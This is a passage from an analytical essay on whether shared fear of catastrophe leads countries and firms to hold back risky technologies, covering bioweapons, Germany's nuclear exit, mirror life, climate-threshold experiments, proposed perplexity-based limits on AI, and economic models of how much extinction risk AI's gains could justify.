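The United States renounced biological weapons in November 1969, after a six-month review concluded that they gave it no compelling military advantage. President Richard Nixon also warned of their "massive, unpredictable, and potentially uncontrollable consequences", which sounds like a shared danger. In 1972 governments agreed on the Biological Weapons Convention, which banned countries from developing, producing or stockpiling the weapons but had no inspectors.

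How much the United States gave up is disputed. *President Nixon's Decision to Renounce the U.S. Offensive Biological Weapons Program* (Tucker and Mahan, 2009) describes an advanced programme with its own laboratory, test site and factory for filling bombs. Secret field trials had shown that the weapons could kill huge numbers of people. Issues in Science and Technology's *Biological warfare* suggests that Nixon was trying to persuade poorer countries that germ weapons were useless, before they acquired them as a cheap counter to American nuclear weapons. The weapons may therefore have been powerful but worth little to the United States, which already had thousands of nuclear warheads and had more to lose if other countries found a cheap substitute.

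The Soviet Union joined the convention and broke it for nearly two decades. According to *Bioweapons from Russia*, in Issues in Science and Technology, its programme included five military facilities and nearly 50 other institutes and factories, many of them disguised as civilian drug research. The West did not learn the programme's full extent until senior scientists defected in 1989 and 1992. Zilinskas's *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (2016) explains that Moscow wanted to engineer microbes more useful in war than natural ones. One aim was to make bacteria resistant to antibiotics, one of the experiments Berg and his colleagues had asked everyone to put off.

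American officials relied on the convention in the meantime. In June 1982 the NIH's advisory committee considered a rule against using recombinant DNA for germ weapons, but decided that the convention already covered such use.

Suspicion probably made the cheating worse. Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012) reports that weapons experts Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas concluded that Soviet officials produced more anthrax at least partly because they wrongly believed the United States was still making it. Inspectors might have corrected this belief. But the belief explains only why part of the programme grew, and a government that built dozens of secret institutes probably wanted the weapons for other reasons too.

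Fear of an accident did not stop the programme either. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed dozens of people. The authorities blamed contaminated meat, and the work continued.

### Germany gives up nuclear power

Unlike these cases, nuclear power had already delivered benefits on a large scale when some countries gave it up. Italians voted against it in 1987, the year after the Chernobyl accident, and Italy shut its last reactors in 1990. After a tsunami caused meltdowns at Japan's Fukushima plant in March 2011, Germany immediately closed almost half of its reactors and decided to close the rest by 2022.

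The most detailed estimate of the phase-out's cost is in *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* by Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2019). They found that coal-fired power and imports had replaced most of the lost electricity, at a cost to society of about $12 billion a year. More than 70 percent of that was the value they placed on about 1,100 additional deaths a year, mainly from air pollution, according to Marginal Revolution's *Nuclear Energy Saves Lives* (2020). Even the highest estimates of the savings from reduced accident risk and nuclear waste were far smaller than the total cost.

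Three years later, Jarvis and colleagues (2022) published a version with a lower range of €3 billion to €8 billion a year. They still concluded that policymakers would have had to greatly overestimate the risk or cost of an accident to think the exit worthwhile. Germany therefore seems to have accepted a real loss out of fear, and it did so alone. Neighbouring France kept its reactors, and an accident there could still have harmed Germans, so the exit removed only part of the danger.

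The German exit shows that fear can lead a country to do itself considerable harm, but it is weaker evidence that voters will knowingly make a large sacrifice. The loss was only about 0.1 to 0.2 percent of German national income, tiny compared with what many people expect from AI. Most Germans also may not have known they were bearing it. A death from coal smoke looks like any other death from heart or lung disease, and World Nuclear News' *US study estimates costs of German nuclear phase-out* quotes the economists as saying that the public had a relatively limited understanding of the harm from air pollution. People could see that electricity had become more expensive, but that was the smaller part of the loss.

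### Mirror life

In December 2024 nearly 40 scientists, including two Nobel laureates, published a warning in the journal *Science* about mirror bacteria, a hypothetical form of life. Many of the molecules in living things come in left-handed and right-handed forms, like gloves. Natural organisms have DNA made from right-handed parts and proteins made from left-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would reverse both.

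Immune systems recognise microbes largely by the shape of their molecules, so they might fail to notice a mirror bacterium. It could cause fatal infections in people, animals and plants, with few natural enemies to stop it spreading. The group's report called for work towards such an organism to stop immediately, though it was probably at least a decade away, according to The Express Tribune's *'Mirror bacteria' synthesis could pose threat to humanity, experts warn*.

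As in 1974, some of the people calling for restraint had wanted to do the work themselves. Kate Adamala, a biologist at the University of Minnesota, had taken early steps towards a mirror cell before she gave up the project. Particle News' *Scientists renew push to ban mirror life research after new warning* reports that in 2019 the US National Science Foundation awarded nearly $4 million for related research at two other universities.

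The warning quickly won support. Germany's Central Committee on Biological Safety examined the analysis in 2025 and backed its main findings. Hundreds of scientists and other experts supported safeguards at meetings in Asilomar and at the Institut Pasteur in Paris, and the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, a research funder, refused to fund the creation of mirror organisms. But these were decisions by scientists and funders. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) wrote in October that they still needed to secure commitments from policymakers.

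Scientists have not had to give up much so far by avoiding mirror life. Mirror molecules might make longer-lasting drugs, and ZME Science also mentions manufacturing processes that resist contamination. But chemists can make many of these molecules without a living mirror organism, and the warning did not call for an end to that research. Nobody knows how to build the organism yet, so no company is losing sales and no laboratory is about to overtake another. Mirror life is a good example of people acting early on an uncertain danger, but the agreement will not face a serious test until someone is close to building the organism and expects to profit from it.

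### The cases that are easy to miss

A few famous examples could mislead readers about how often fear works. AI Impacts has tried to collect cases more systematically. Its list, *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, starts with geoengineering, which would cool the planet, for instance by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. The list puts geoengineering's potential value at $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by the middle of the century, far more than any of the cases above. Yet no country has tried it, and opposition from scientists has held back even the research that might show whether it would work.

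This is probably the best example of restraint despite a very large promised gain. But a country that sprayed to cool the planet would pay the cost and take the blame, while most of the benefit went to other countries, including its rivals. Spraying is therefore less tempting than a technology whose owner can sell it or use it to defeat an enemy.

AI Impacts has also studied nuclear power and human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine (Korzekwa 2023, *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project*). Such trials might have saved many lives if they had brought forward the COVID-19 vaccines. But the main objection to them was ethical and had little to do with a disaster that would strike everyone. AI Impacts looks for restraint of this kind, so its collection provides little evidence about shared fear.

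Any list of technologies that people gave up also leaves out those they feared but built anyway, such as the Soviet germ weapons programme. It doesn't count the other scientists who worried about an experiment, decided the risk was acceptable and never wrote a letter about it. The listed cases can help explain when restraint works, but they can't show how often it does.

### Does fear fade when nothing goes wrong?

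Fear of gene splicing faded within a few years, and the lack of accidents was an important reason. The National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981* recounts that the NIH eased its precautions for *E. coli* after no such experiment had caused harm. But scientists had also learned why accidents were unlikely. In 1977 experts on infection concluded that the K-12 strain was very unlikely to become able to cause an epidemic. Biologists also discovered that animal genes contain interruptions that bacteria cannot edit out, so bacteria would usually be unable to use those genes. These findings were evidence that the danger itself was smaller than feared, and biologists had good reason to take them into account.

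The history of German nuclear power looks more like complacency. A 2002 law committed Germany to a gradual exit from nuclear power. In 2010, 24 years after Chernobyl, Angela Merkel's government decided to let the reactors run longer. It reversed that decision within days of the Fukushima accident, even though the accident revealed very little about the safety of reactors in Germany, where large tsunamis are not a threat.

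Fear then faded again, but this time the restraint lasted. Nuclear power became more valuable when Russia cut off gas supplies in 2022, but Germany postponed the closure of its last three reactors by only a few months. It shut them in April 2023, when a poll for the broadcaster ARD found that 59 percent of Germans thought the exit was wrong. By then the operators had been planning for closure for more than a decade, and most of the other reactors were already out of use. Belgium, by contrast, still had working reactors when it repealed its 2003 exit law in 2025. Restraint can therefore outlast the fear that produced it if it has become hard to undo.

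A long period without an AI disaster would be harder to interpret than the safe experiments of the 1970s. Biologists could start with the mildest cases, and millions of harmless experiments with weakened *E. coli* were good evidence about the next one. The main fear about AI concerns systems more capable than any people have tested. Years of safe use of weaker systems might reassure ministers without being much evidence about a superintelligence.

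### Does restraint last longer when no rival gains from it?

The four cases mostly fit this idea. Germany could close its reactors without fearing that France would use cheaper electricity to threaten it. Biologists kept the 1974 moratorium when they stood to gain mainly scientific credit, and began to bend the rules when companies were competing to make insulin. The convention on germ weapons involved military rivals, and one of them cheated on an enormous scale.

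But the cases also differ in other ways. The NIH could punish scientists who broke its rules, whereas nobody could inspect a Soviet laboratory. The losses from restraint were also small in some of the cases where it held. Four cases are too few to separate the effects of these differences from the effect of having no rival.

The United States is a partial exception, because it gave up germ weapons before the convention existed and then complied with the convention while its main rival, the Soviet Union, was breaking it. It complied partly because it did not know how much the Soviets were cheating. It also had nuclear weapons to deter a germ attack, so even a large Soviet lead in germ weapons was unlikely to leave it defenceless. A government that expected a rival's superintelligence to cancel out its nuclear weapons would not have that protection.

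## Does uncertainty about the danger undo its effect?

Biologists held back from gene splicing and mirror life before anyone had shown that either was dangerous, but they gave up little by doing so. When restraint means giving up a lot, what the parties are unsure about matters more. They may not know how bad a disaster would be (*impact uncertainty*) or how far they can go before it strikes (*threshold uncertainty*). Research on climate agreements suggests that threshold uncertainty harms cooperation far more.

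### Why a known threshold helps

Barrett (2013) asked in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* whether fear of a catastrophe could make up for weak enforcement. In his model, each country chooses how far to cut its emissions. Each unit cut slightly slows gradual warming for everyone, but a country's own costs rise steeply as it cuts more. If total cuts fall short of a threshold, every country also suffers a catastrophic loss.

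In one of Barrett's examples, 20 countries must cut emissions by 600 units between them, or 30 each, to avoid a catastrophe. Each unit cut also reduces gradual warming, which is worth 1 to every country. A country that cuts q units pays q²/2, so cutting 30 costs it 450. A country that cheats does best to cut only one unit, at a cost of 0.5. It saves 449.5 and loses 29 through extra gradual warming, a net gain of 420.5. But if the other countries cut only their share, its cheating also brings on the catastrophe. If the catastrophe would cost it more than 420.5, it has no reason to cheat, which is what Barrett means when he says that "nature herself enforces" the agreement.

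The countries are then in a coordination game. They still need a treaty, because a country that expects the others to do nothing can't prevent the catastrophe alone and won't try. If the loss is between 50 and 420.5, the countries as a group are still better off avoiding the catastrophe, but they face a prisoner's dilemma because each gains by cheating.

Uncertainty about the size of the loss changes little. If countries are neutral about risk and think the loss is equally likely to be 200 or 1,000, they can act on the average of 600, which is still more than they would gain by cheating.

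Uncertainty about the threshold has a much larger effect. If nobody knows how much the countries have to cut, one country's cheating makes disaster only somewhat more likely rather than certain, and the country may accept that risk in return for a large saving. Barrett concludes that an uncertain threshold usually makes cooperation more important without making it easier.

Countries would still act if they thought the possible loss was infinite. The economist Martin Weitzman showed that, under certain assumptions about rare catastrophes, it is worth doing everything possible to reduce the risk. Barrett points out that each country would then act whether or not the others did. People who fear that AI could cause human extinction sometimes reason similarly. But individuals don't treat their own deaths as an infinite loss, since they accept small risks of dying for money or convenience. There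 is little reason to expect governments to be different.

### An experiment with poker chips

*Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) tested the theory on 400 students at the University of Magdeburg in Germany. The students played in groups of ten, with ten groups for each of four versions of the game. Each player could give the group up to 10 chips costing €0.10 each and up to 10 costing €1 each. Every chip given earned each player in the group €0.05.

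In the basic version, each player lost €15 if the group gave fewer than 150 chips. In the second, the loss was somewhere between €10 and €20. In the third, the threshold was somewhere between 100 and 200 chips, and in the fourth, both were uncertain. Players first proposed a target for the group and pledged a number of chips, but neither was binding. After they gave their chips, a computerised spinning wheel determined any uncertain loss or threshold.

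The table shows what one player would earn on average, including €20 that players could not spend on chips.

| One player's choice | Threshold is 150; the other nine give 15 each | Threshold is between 100 and 200; the other nine give 20 each |
|---|---|---|
| Gives as many as the others | €32.50 | €30.00 |
| Gives only the 10 cheap chips | €22.25 | €38.00 |
| Gives nothing | €22.75 | €37.00 |

When the threshold is known, a player who gives nothing saves €6 on chips but brings on the €15 loss. When the threshold is uncertain, each expensive chip lowers the chance of disaster by one percentage point, which is worth €0.15 to the player who gives it. Adding the €0.05 that every chip earns, the player gets back €0.20 on a chip that costs €1. The group gets back €2, so everyone would be better off if everyone gave.

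If all ten players give only their cheap chips, the group reaches 100, where disaster is certain. Even the cheap chips are then a waste of money, so a purely selfish player gives nothing. Each player would end up with €16, compared with €30 if all had given everything.

The results mostly followed the theory. Eight of the ten groups avoided disaster when they knew everything in advance, and all ten did when only the size of the loss was uncertain. But when only the threshold was uncertain, average giving fell from about 151 chips to 77. Disaster was certain for nine groups and 93 percent likely for the tenth. When both were uncertain, disaster was certain for seven groups and at least 80 percent likely for the other three.

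Uncertainty about the threshold also changed how players used their promises. When they knew the threshold, 98 percent gave at least what they had pledged. When only the threshold was uncertain, they proposed higher targets, averaging 166 chips, but 82 percent gave less than they had pledged. Many were using their pledges to try to get others to give more.

Even when the threshold was known, a single player could make a group fail. In both groups that failed when everything was known, one person gave far less than promised.

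### How much uncertainty is too much?

Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, looked for the point where cooperation breaks down. They compared five versions of the game, with 100 students in each. The threshold averaged 150 chips in every version, but the range of possible values varied.

If the range is R chips wide, one more chip lowers the chance of disaster by 1/R, which is worth 15/R euros to the player who gives it. An expensive chip costs that player €0.95 after the €0.05 it earns. Players should therefore keep giving as long as

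**R ≤ 15 / 0.95 ≈ 15.8**

| Threshold | What an extra €1 chip is worth to its giver | Groups that ruled out disaster | Players who kept their pledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | €15.05, if it is the 150th | 8 of 10 | 98 percent |
| 145 to 155 | €1.55 | 4 of 10 | 80 percent |
| 140 to 160 | €0.80 | 0 of 10 | 55 percent |
| 135 to 165 | €0.55 | 0 of 10 | 46 percent |
| 100 to 200 | €0.20 | 0 of 10 | 18 percent |

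Cooperation broke down about where the formula predicted. The players were just as afraid of losing €15 in every version, so the versions differed in how much each player could do to prevent the loss.

Under the formula, greater fear can also make up for greater uncertainty. With a loss of €95 instead of €15, even the range from 100 to 200 would be narrow enough for stable cooperation. A danger as large as human extinction might therefore motivate restraint even when the threshold is very uncertain, but only among parties who believe the danger is real.

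People still give more when the threshold for disaster is uncertain than when there is no threshold. In *Negotiating to Avoid "Gradual" versus "Dangerous" Climate Change*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) added a version in which chips earned money for the group but there was no disaster to avoid. Groups gave an average of 49 chips in that version and 77 with an uncertain threshold, where about a quarter of players gave some of their expensive chips. Fear had made players more generous, but the extra chips almost never lowered the chance of disaster because nearly every group still gave fewer than 100.

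### When the loss is unlikely or restraint is expensive

A 2008 game by Milinski and colleagues shows why the probability of the loss matters too. Six players each started with €40 and could put €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund in each of ten rounds. If the fund fell short of €120, each player had a 90 percent chance of losing whatever money they had left. Only five of ten groups reached the target. Barrett thinks the main reason the others failed was almost certainly that players could not talk to each other.

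If the players share the cost equally, each keeps €20. If nobody gives anything and the chance of loss is 90 percent, each keeps €4 on average. At a 50 percent chance, each keeps €20 on average, so cooperation gains them nothing. Below 50 percent, the group does better to take the risk, even though it knows exactly where the threshold is.

*Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) used a similar game to test whether a warning could restore cooperation. The 240 players could make proposals and pledges at the start and again halfway through. Some groups knew that the threshold was $120, while others knew only that it was between $0 and $240. Halfway through, some of the uncertain groups unexpectedly learned that the range had narrowed.

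Groups that knew the threshold had a 90 percent chance of avoiding disaster, compared with 42 percent for those that did not. Narrowing the range to between $84 and $156 did not help, but narrowing it to between $108 and $132 raised the chance to 61 percent. With only ten groups in each version, that improvement could have been luck. Only two of the ten groups given the narrowest range contributed the $132 that would have made them safe, though it would have cost each player only $2 more than an equal share of $120.

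Uncertainty did less harm here than in the chip game, where groups with the widest range had almost no chance of avoiding disaster. One possible reason is that these players could see what others gave in each round and respond. The ranges also differed, so a group that gave $101 of a possible $240 had already reduced its risk, whereas a group that gave 77 chips had achieved nothing because the range began at 100.

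Hurlstone, White and Newell's *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points* reports a larger online experiment that also varied how much players had to give up. The 750 players were in groups of five, and each started with 40 tokens. All 25 groups that knew they had to give 100 tokens, or 20 per player, succeeded, compared with 64 percent of the groups that knew they had to give 150, or 30 per player.

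The players with the higher target still had good reason to cooperate, because success left each with 10 tokens, compared with 4 if nobody gave anything. But success with the lower target left each with 20, so the higher target reduced the benefit of cooperation from 16 tokens to 6. The danger and the clarity of the threshold were the same for both targets, so the larger sacrifice caused the failures. This is the most direct laboratory evidence that having to give up a larger gain can weaken the effect of a shared danger.

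Hurlstone and colleagues also warned some groups halfway through that the threshold was higher than expected. These groups then gave more, but only 28 percent reached 150 tokens after a rough warning and 36 percent after a precise one. Among groups that knew from the start that the threshold was between 100 and 200, 28 percent reached 150. Warnings about a real danger may be harder to interpret than a message on a screen. Rietkerk, Skiba and colleagues (2025), in *Ambiguity of early warning signals for climate tipping points*, point out that apparent warning signs in climate data can have other explanations.

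### How far do these games resemble decisions about AI?

Students and online volunteers playing for small sums are poor stand-ins for governments. The chip game's organisers also made sure that no player could leave with less money than they brought. Larger stakes could make governments more careful, but they could also make cheating more tempting. Hurlstone and colleagues warn that it is very hard to match a game's numbers to a real negotiation, so we can't draw precise conclusions about climate or AI from the width of the range that players could tolerate.

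The games also leave out rivalry for power. A player who gives nothing keeps more money but cannot use it to threaten anyone, so R in the earlier condition for restraint is close to zero. A state that falls behind in AI may fear domination as well as disaster, so cooperation between military rivals is probably harder than in these experiments.

Disaster in the games also depends on everyone's combined giving, whereas a single AI developer might lose control of a system and harm everyone, however careful the others are. If all the developers knew the point at which they would lose control, each would have a strong reason to stop before it, because its restraint would make a large difference. But one developer that did not believe in the danger could make the others' restraint worthless.

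Nobody knows at what level of capability people would lose control of AI, or how likely that is. There may be no threshold, and the risk might instead rise gradually. That would be closer to the version of the game with no threshold, where players gave the least. Control may also depend as much on how developers train and monitor their systems as on how capable the systems are. If so, better safety research could raise the safe level of capability, whereas players in the games could not move the threshold.

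An invented example shows how an unknown threshold can lead even a frightened developer into danger. The developer gains 5 from each step forward in capability and loses 1,000 if it loses control. If it knew that the next step would be disastrous, it would stop. But if the threshold is equally likely to be at any of the next 1,000 steps, the next step carries a risk of only 0.1 percent. The expected loss is 1, which is less than the gain of 5, so the developer takes the step.

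Each safe step leaves fewer places where the threshold could be, so the next is slightly riskier, but the developer has no reason to stop until it has taken about 800 steps, when one more would carry a 0.5 percent risk. This plan carries an 80 percent chance of disaster overall, although each step looks worth the risk at the time. The developer here has no rival, and competition would make each step more valuable and the developer slower to stop.

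The games also mostly leave out disagreement about the odds. Players in the chip game could all see the same spinning wheel and knew that the organisers would take their money if they failed. In the version with a known threshold, a player who gave nothing instead of 15 chips would earn €5.25 if no disaster followed. Someone who thought there was less than a 35 percent chance that the €15 loss was real would therefore do better to give nothing. Governments disagree about the odds of an AI catastrophe by much more than that, and no experiment can settle the matter in advance.

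### Can developers draw the line themselves?

If nobody can find the real threshold, developers could agree on an artificial one. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, two of OpenAI's leaders, proposed this on 30 November 2026 in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. The limits would change over time, and developers would have to show they had sufficient safeguards before passing each one. This is a form of *pacing*, which means deliberately slowing, but not stopping, the improvement of AI capabilities.

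An agreed limit needs a measure that everyone can use. A week earlier, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, Jakub Pachocki had suggested perplexity, which measures how well a language model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means the model is as unsure of the next word as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words, so a lower perplexity means better prediction. Developers often use its logarithm, called the loss.

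A limit based on perplexity has some advantages over the more familiar proposal, a limit on computing power. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a commenter from METR, an organisation that tests AI models, who points out that much recent progress seems to come from using computing power more efficiently. A limit on computing power alone would miss that progress, but perplexity would reflect at least some of it.

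Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer of OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, replied on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own figures and offered to work on shared measures, but raised three objections to a limit based on loss:

- It misses much of what makes models capable. Developers measure loss after the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. In a later stage, reinforcement learning, they reward it for such things as solving science problems and writing working code.
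- Developers could easily game it.
- It would push them towards more reinforcement learning, because the limit would not cover those improvements.

Washington and Moscow responded similarly to their 1972 limit on missile launchers, by fitting more warheads to each missile. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimates how much progress might continue under a perplexity limit. Among models that anyone can download, those with the same perplexity improved about 52 percent as fast as the best models overall, with a plausible range of 35 to 75 percent. If the same holds for the leading companies' models, the limit could at most roughly halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure that it does, especially if a limit led companies to put more effort into other kinds of training.

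Even a perfect measure would not give the limit the force of a natural threshold. Players in the chip game stopped cheating when they knew that falling short of 150 would cost them €15. A company that went slightly past an agreed perplexity limit would probably suffer no disaster and might gain customers. The players with an uncertain threshold also set themselves targets, and most gave less than they had promised.

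AI companies have one advantage over those players, who had to make a single choice without seeing what the others did. If companies regularly publish their figures, each can stop holding back when a competitor exceeds the limit. That could be enough in a trust dilemma, but in a prisoner's dilemma they would also need penalties.

The limits in OpenAI's proposal would also move as developers demonstrated better safeguards. This makes the limits easier to accept, but it gives companies a reason to decide that their safeguards are good enough. In a commentary with the same title as the proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, Downes (2026) called this approach a fancy way of saying that there are no limits.

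## How large are the gains, and how much risk would justify giving them up?

Those who keep to a limit on AI give up what they would have gained by going faster. Forecasts of that gain range from one extra percentage point of economic growth a year to control of the world. Even the smallest is large compared with what earlier agreements required countries to give up. One percentage point of American growth is worth about $340 billion in its first year alone, while the EPA expected the ozone treaty to cost the United States $21 billion in total, at 1985 prices.

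### How much richer could AI make people?

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, suggested in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* that AI might make economies grow by 10 to 20 percent a year for a sustained period. American income per person has grown by about 2 percent a year for the past 150 years.

Nothing like that has shown up yet. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), Jason Furman, a Harvard economist and former chair of the White House Council of Economic Advisers, used the Federal Reserve's model of the economy to estimate how much the boom has raised American GDP so far. Companies are spending about $840 billion a year on data centres and the equipment inside them, but they import most of the equipment, so this spending has raised GDP by only about 0.3 percent. Higher share prices, which lead shareholders to spend more, bring the total to about 0.6 percent.

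These figures cover only the spending the boom has caused, not any gains from people using AI to get more done. Furman calls the signs of such gains "debatable and not large". In a Federal Reserve staff paper, *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) also find small effects on productivity so far. They think the recent rise in productivity probably has older causes, and note that most firms use AI lightly or not at all.

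Small effects today are weak evidence about the future if most firms have barely started using AI. According to 冯 (2026), in *AI真的提高了生产力了吗*, Furman expects AI to raise growth in output per hour from 1.5 percent a year to about 2.5 percent, not to the 10 percent that some in Silicon Valley hope for. After twenty years, an economy growing at 1.5 percent is 1.35 times its original size, compared with 1.64 times at 2.5 percent and 6.7 times at 10 percent. On Furman's forecast, AI would make people about 22 percent richer than they would be without it. If growth reached 10 percent, they would be five times as rich.

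The main reason to doubt the higher figure is that inventions take time to come into use. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but they think people and organisations will determine how fast society changes. In medicine, their example, AI may well find new drugs much faster, but each drug still has to go through clinical trials that take years. A hospital or regulator that needs ten years to change its habits will still need much of that time even if the software improves every month.

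If Kapoor and colleagues are right, society would lose less from slower AI progress than it seems, because institutions would still be catching up with the AI they already have. They would rather speed up the institutions, for instance by finding quicker ways to test drugs. They also criticise people who treat slower AI as the main way to keep society safe.

### How decisive would a military lead be?

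Some people expect the first country with a superintelligence to be able to dominate the rest. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whose 2024 forecast reportedly influenced policymakers in Washington, wrote that the free world's survival would be at stake. That year, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AGI first. If the first country could dominate the rest, no economic forecast measures what a country would give up by falling behind.

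Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, doubt that coming first would be enough. They imagine AI systems improving through a series of levels. A country at level 30 might dominate one at level 15, but it is much less clear that a country at level 30 could dominate one at level 29. To win in the sense that matters, a country would need a very long lead, and several things make one hard to get:

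- Copying is easier than inventing, so laggards tend to catch up. They can train their own models on the leader's outputs.
- A rival could steal the model or attack the project, as Katzke and Futerman also warned. On a five-point scale of security, people generally put AI companies at two or three, and only a five would keep out the best-resourced spies.
- Military strength depends partly on having large numbers of weapons such as drones. Robotics has progressed slowly, so a brilliant design might wait years for a factory.

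The usual answer is that AI could start to improve itself and suddenly turn a lead of a few months into an enormous one. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply, like Katzke and Futerman, that such a sudden leap could leave nobody in control. They admit that none of these points is conclusive. For example, AI might also improve a company's defences against theft.

Their doubts about domination reduce the reward for winning more than they reduce the fear of losing. They illustrate the race with payoffs in which only the order matters. A country that races alone first gets 4, compared with 3 if both hold back, and they lower the 4 to 3. But a country that holds back alone still gets 0, compared with 1 if both race. A government can therefore agree that domination is unlikely and still refuse to hold back alone.

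AI could also be very valuable in war without giving anyone control of the world. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that it may help a country find its enemy's missiles and nuclear submarines. A frightened enemy might respond by keeping its weapons ready to launch at a moment's notice.

### What a pause would give up

A country that pauses AI for two years and then carries on gives up two years of AI-driven growth, though both supporters and opponents of a pause often argue as though the whole benefit of AI were at stake. Suppose AI would make the country's economy grow by 10 percent a year, and growth drops to 1.5 percent during the pause. Twenty years after the pause began, the economy would be 15 percent smaller than without the pause. If AI would instead bring growth of 2.5 percent, as Furman forecasts, the economy would be 1.9 percent smaller.

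Even these figures are probably too high, because a pause in building more powerful AI need not stop anyone from using existing models. Furman thinks businesses use only a small part of what these models can do, and that AI would keep raising productivity even if the models never improved.

The economy would also suffer straight away if investors took fright. Furman simulated an end to the data-centre boom that also wiped out the gains in AI shares. Growth falls by about half a percentage point in the first year and a quarter of a point in the second, which is unpleasant but far from a recession. He stresses that this is only one model. A crash that spread to the banks could be worse.

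How much a pause would weaken a country militarily depends mostly on whether its rivals pause too. If they don't, its government would have to be very confident that they couldn't gain a decisive lead in two years.

### How much risk would people accept?

Suppose one country, or all countries acting together, could choose between having advanced AI and never having it. AI would make everyone richer but might kill everyone. How high could the risk be before the gamble stopped being worthwhile?

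The Stanford economist Charles Jones answered this question in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023) with the tools that governments use to decide how much to spend on road safety. He starts from the value Americans put on their lives, inferred from what they will pay to avoid small risks of death. A typical figure is $10 million for a 40-year-old with 40 years left, or about $250,000 a year. Average consumption is around $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth about six times what a person consumes in it.

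The other factor is how quickly the benefit of extra money shrinks as people get richer. Economists describe this with a number called *risk aversion*. If it is 1 (*logarithmic utility*), each doubling of income adds the same amount to a person's well-being. If it is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, and if it is 3, a quarter as much.

The following example simplifies Jones's approach by making AI's whole effect arrive at once. Let today's well-being be 6, and death 0. If AI multiplies consumption by x and risk aversion is γ, well-being rises to

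**u(x) = 6 + ln x** when γ = 1, and **u(x) = 6 + (1 − x^(1−γ)) / (γ − 1)** when γ is higher

where ln is the natural logarithm. The gamble is worthwhile as long as the risk of extinction is below

**1 − 6 / u(x)**

If AI makes everyone ten times richer, well-being rises from 6 to 8.3 under logarithmic utility. The highest acceptable risk is then 1 − 6/8.3, or about 28 percent. With risk aversion of 2, well-being rises only to 6.9, and the highest acceptable risk falls to 13 percent.

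| How much richer AI makes people | Logarithmic utility | Risk aversion of 2 | Risk aversion of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 percent (Furman's forecast after 20 years) | 3.2% | 2.9% | 2.6% |
| Ten times | 28% | 13% | 7.6% |
| Infinitely | Anything below 100% | 14.3% | 7.7% |

With risk aversion of 2 or 3, infinite wealth would justify hardly more risk than a tenfold gain. People ten times as rich as today would already have nearly all the benefit that money can give them, and they need to be alive to enjoy it. Someone who expects AI to end scarcity should therefore be willing to run a higher risk than someone who expects Furman's modest gains, but not an unlimited one, unless they think extra money keeps most of its value however rich people become.

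The first row shows how much the choice of forecast still matters at the lower end. If AI will make people only a fifth richer, even someone who cares a lot about money should refuse a 4 percent risk.

### When growth and danger continue for years

Jones first considers an AI that adds 10 percent to consumption every year it runs, with a 1 percent chance of extinction each year, a figure he made up for illustration. A year of life is worth six years' consumption, so a 1 percent chance of losing it is as bad as losing 6 percent of a year's consumption. That is less than the 10 percent gain, so people should start running the AI.

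As people grow richer, however, their lives become more valuable to them, and they should stop when a year of life is worth ten times their consumption. With logarithmic utility, they reach that point after 40 years, when they are 55 times richer and have run a one-in-three risk of extinction. With risk aversion of 2, they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57 percent richer and have run a 4 percent risk.

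If the danger is 2 percent a year instead of 1 percent, nobody should start, because the yearly cost is then 12 percent of consumption, already more than the gain. Experts disagree by far more than one percentage point, yet for someone with logarithmic utility that one point changes the best choice from 40 years of explosive growth to none.

In a second model, Jones compares AI with ordinary growth of 2 percent a year. The risk comes only once, when people switch the AI on. The table gives the highest risk worth taking. The last column adds the possibility that AI halves the death rate, which would double life expectancy from 100 years to 200.

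| Risk aversion | 10 percent growth | Infinite wealth at once | 10 percent growth and lives twice as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (almost logarithmic) | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

With risk aversion of 2 or 3, the limits are lower than in the simplified example, partly because people would still get richer without AI. Jones prefers these values to logarithmic utility, which would justify almost any chance of extinction in return for infinite wealth, an implication he finds unappealing. Many economists assume values above 1 for other reasons.

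Longer lives would justify accepting far more risk than greater wealth would. Unlike extra money, an extra hundred years of life is worth about as much to a rich person as to a poor one. A government that expects AI to bring only more goods should be very cautious, while one that expects it to cure ageing could rationally accept a one-in-four chance that it kills everyone. Kapoor and colleagues' point about clinical trials also matters here, because trials affect how soon those extra years would arrive.

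Jones lists several limitations of his models. They treat a 10 percent chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10 percent of people, although many would say extinction is much worse. They also leave out the possibility of waiting until AI is safer.

### The risk that would justify a pause

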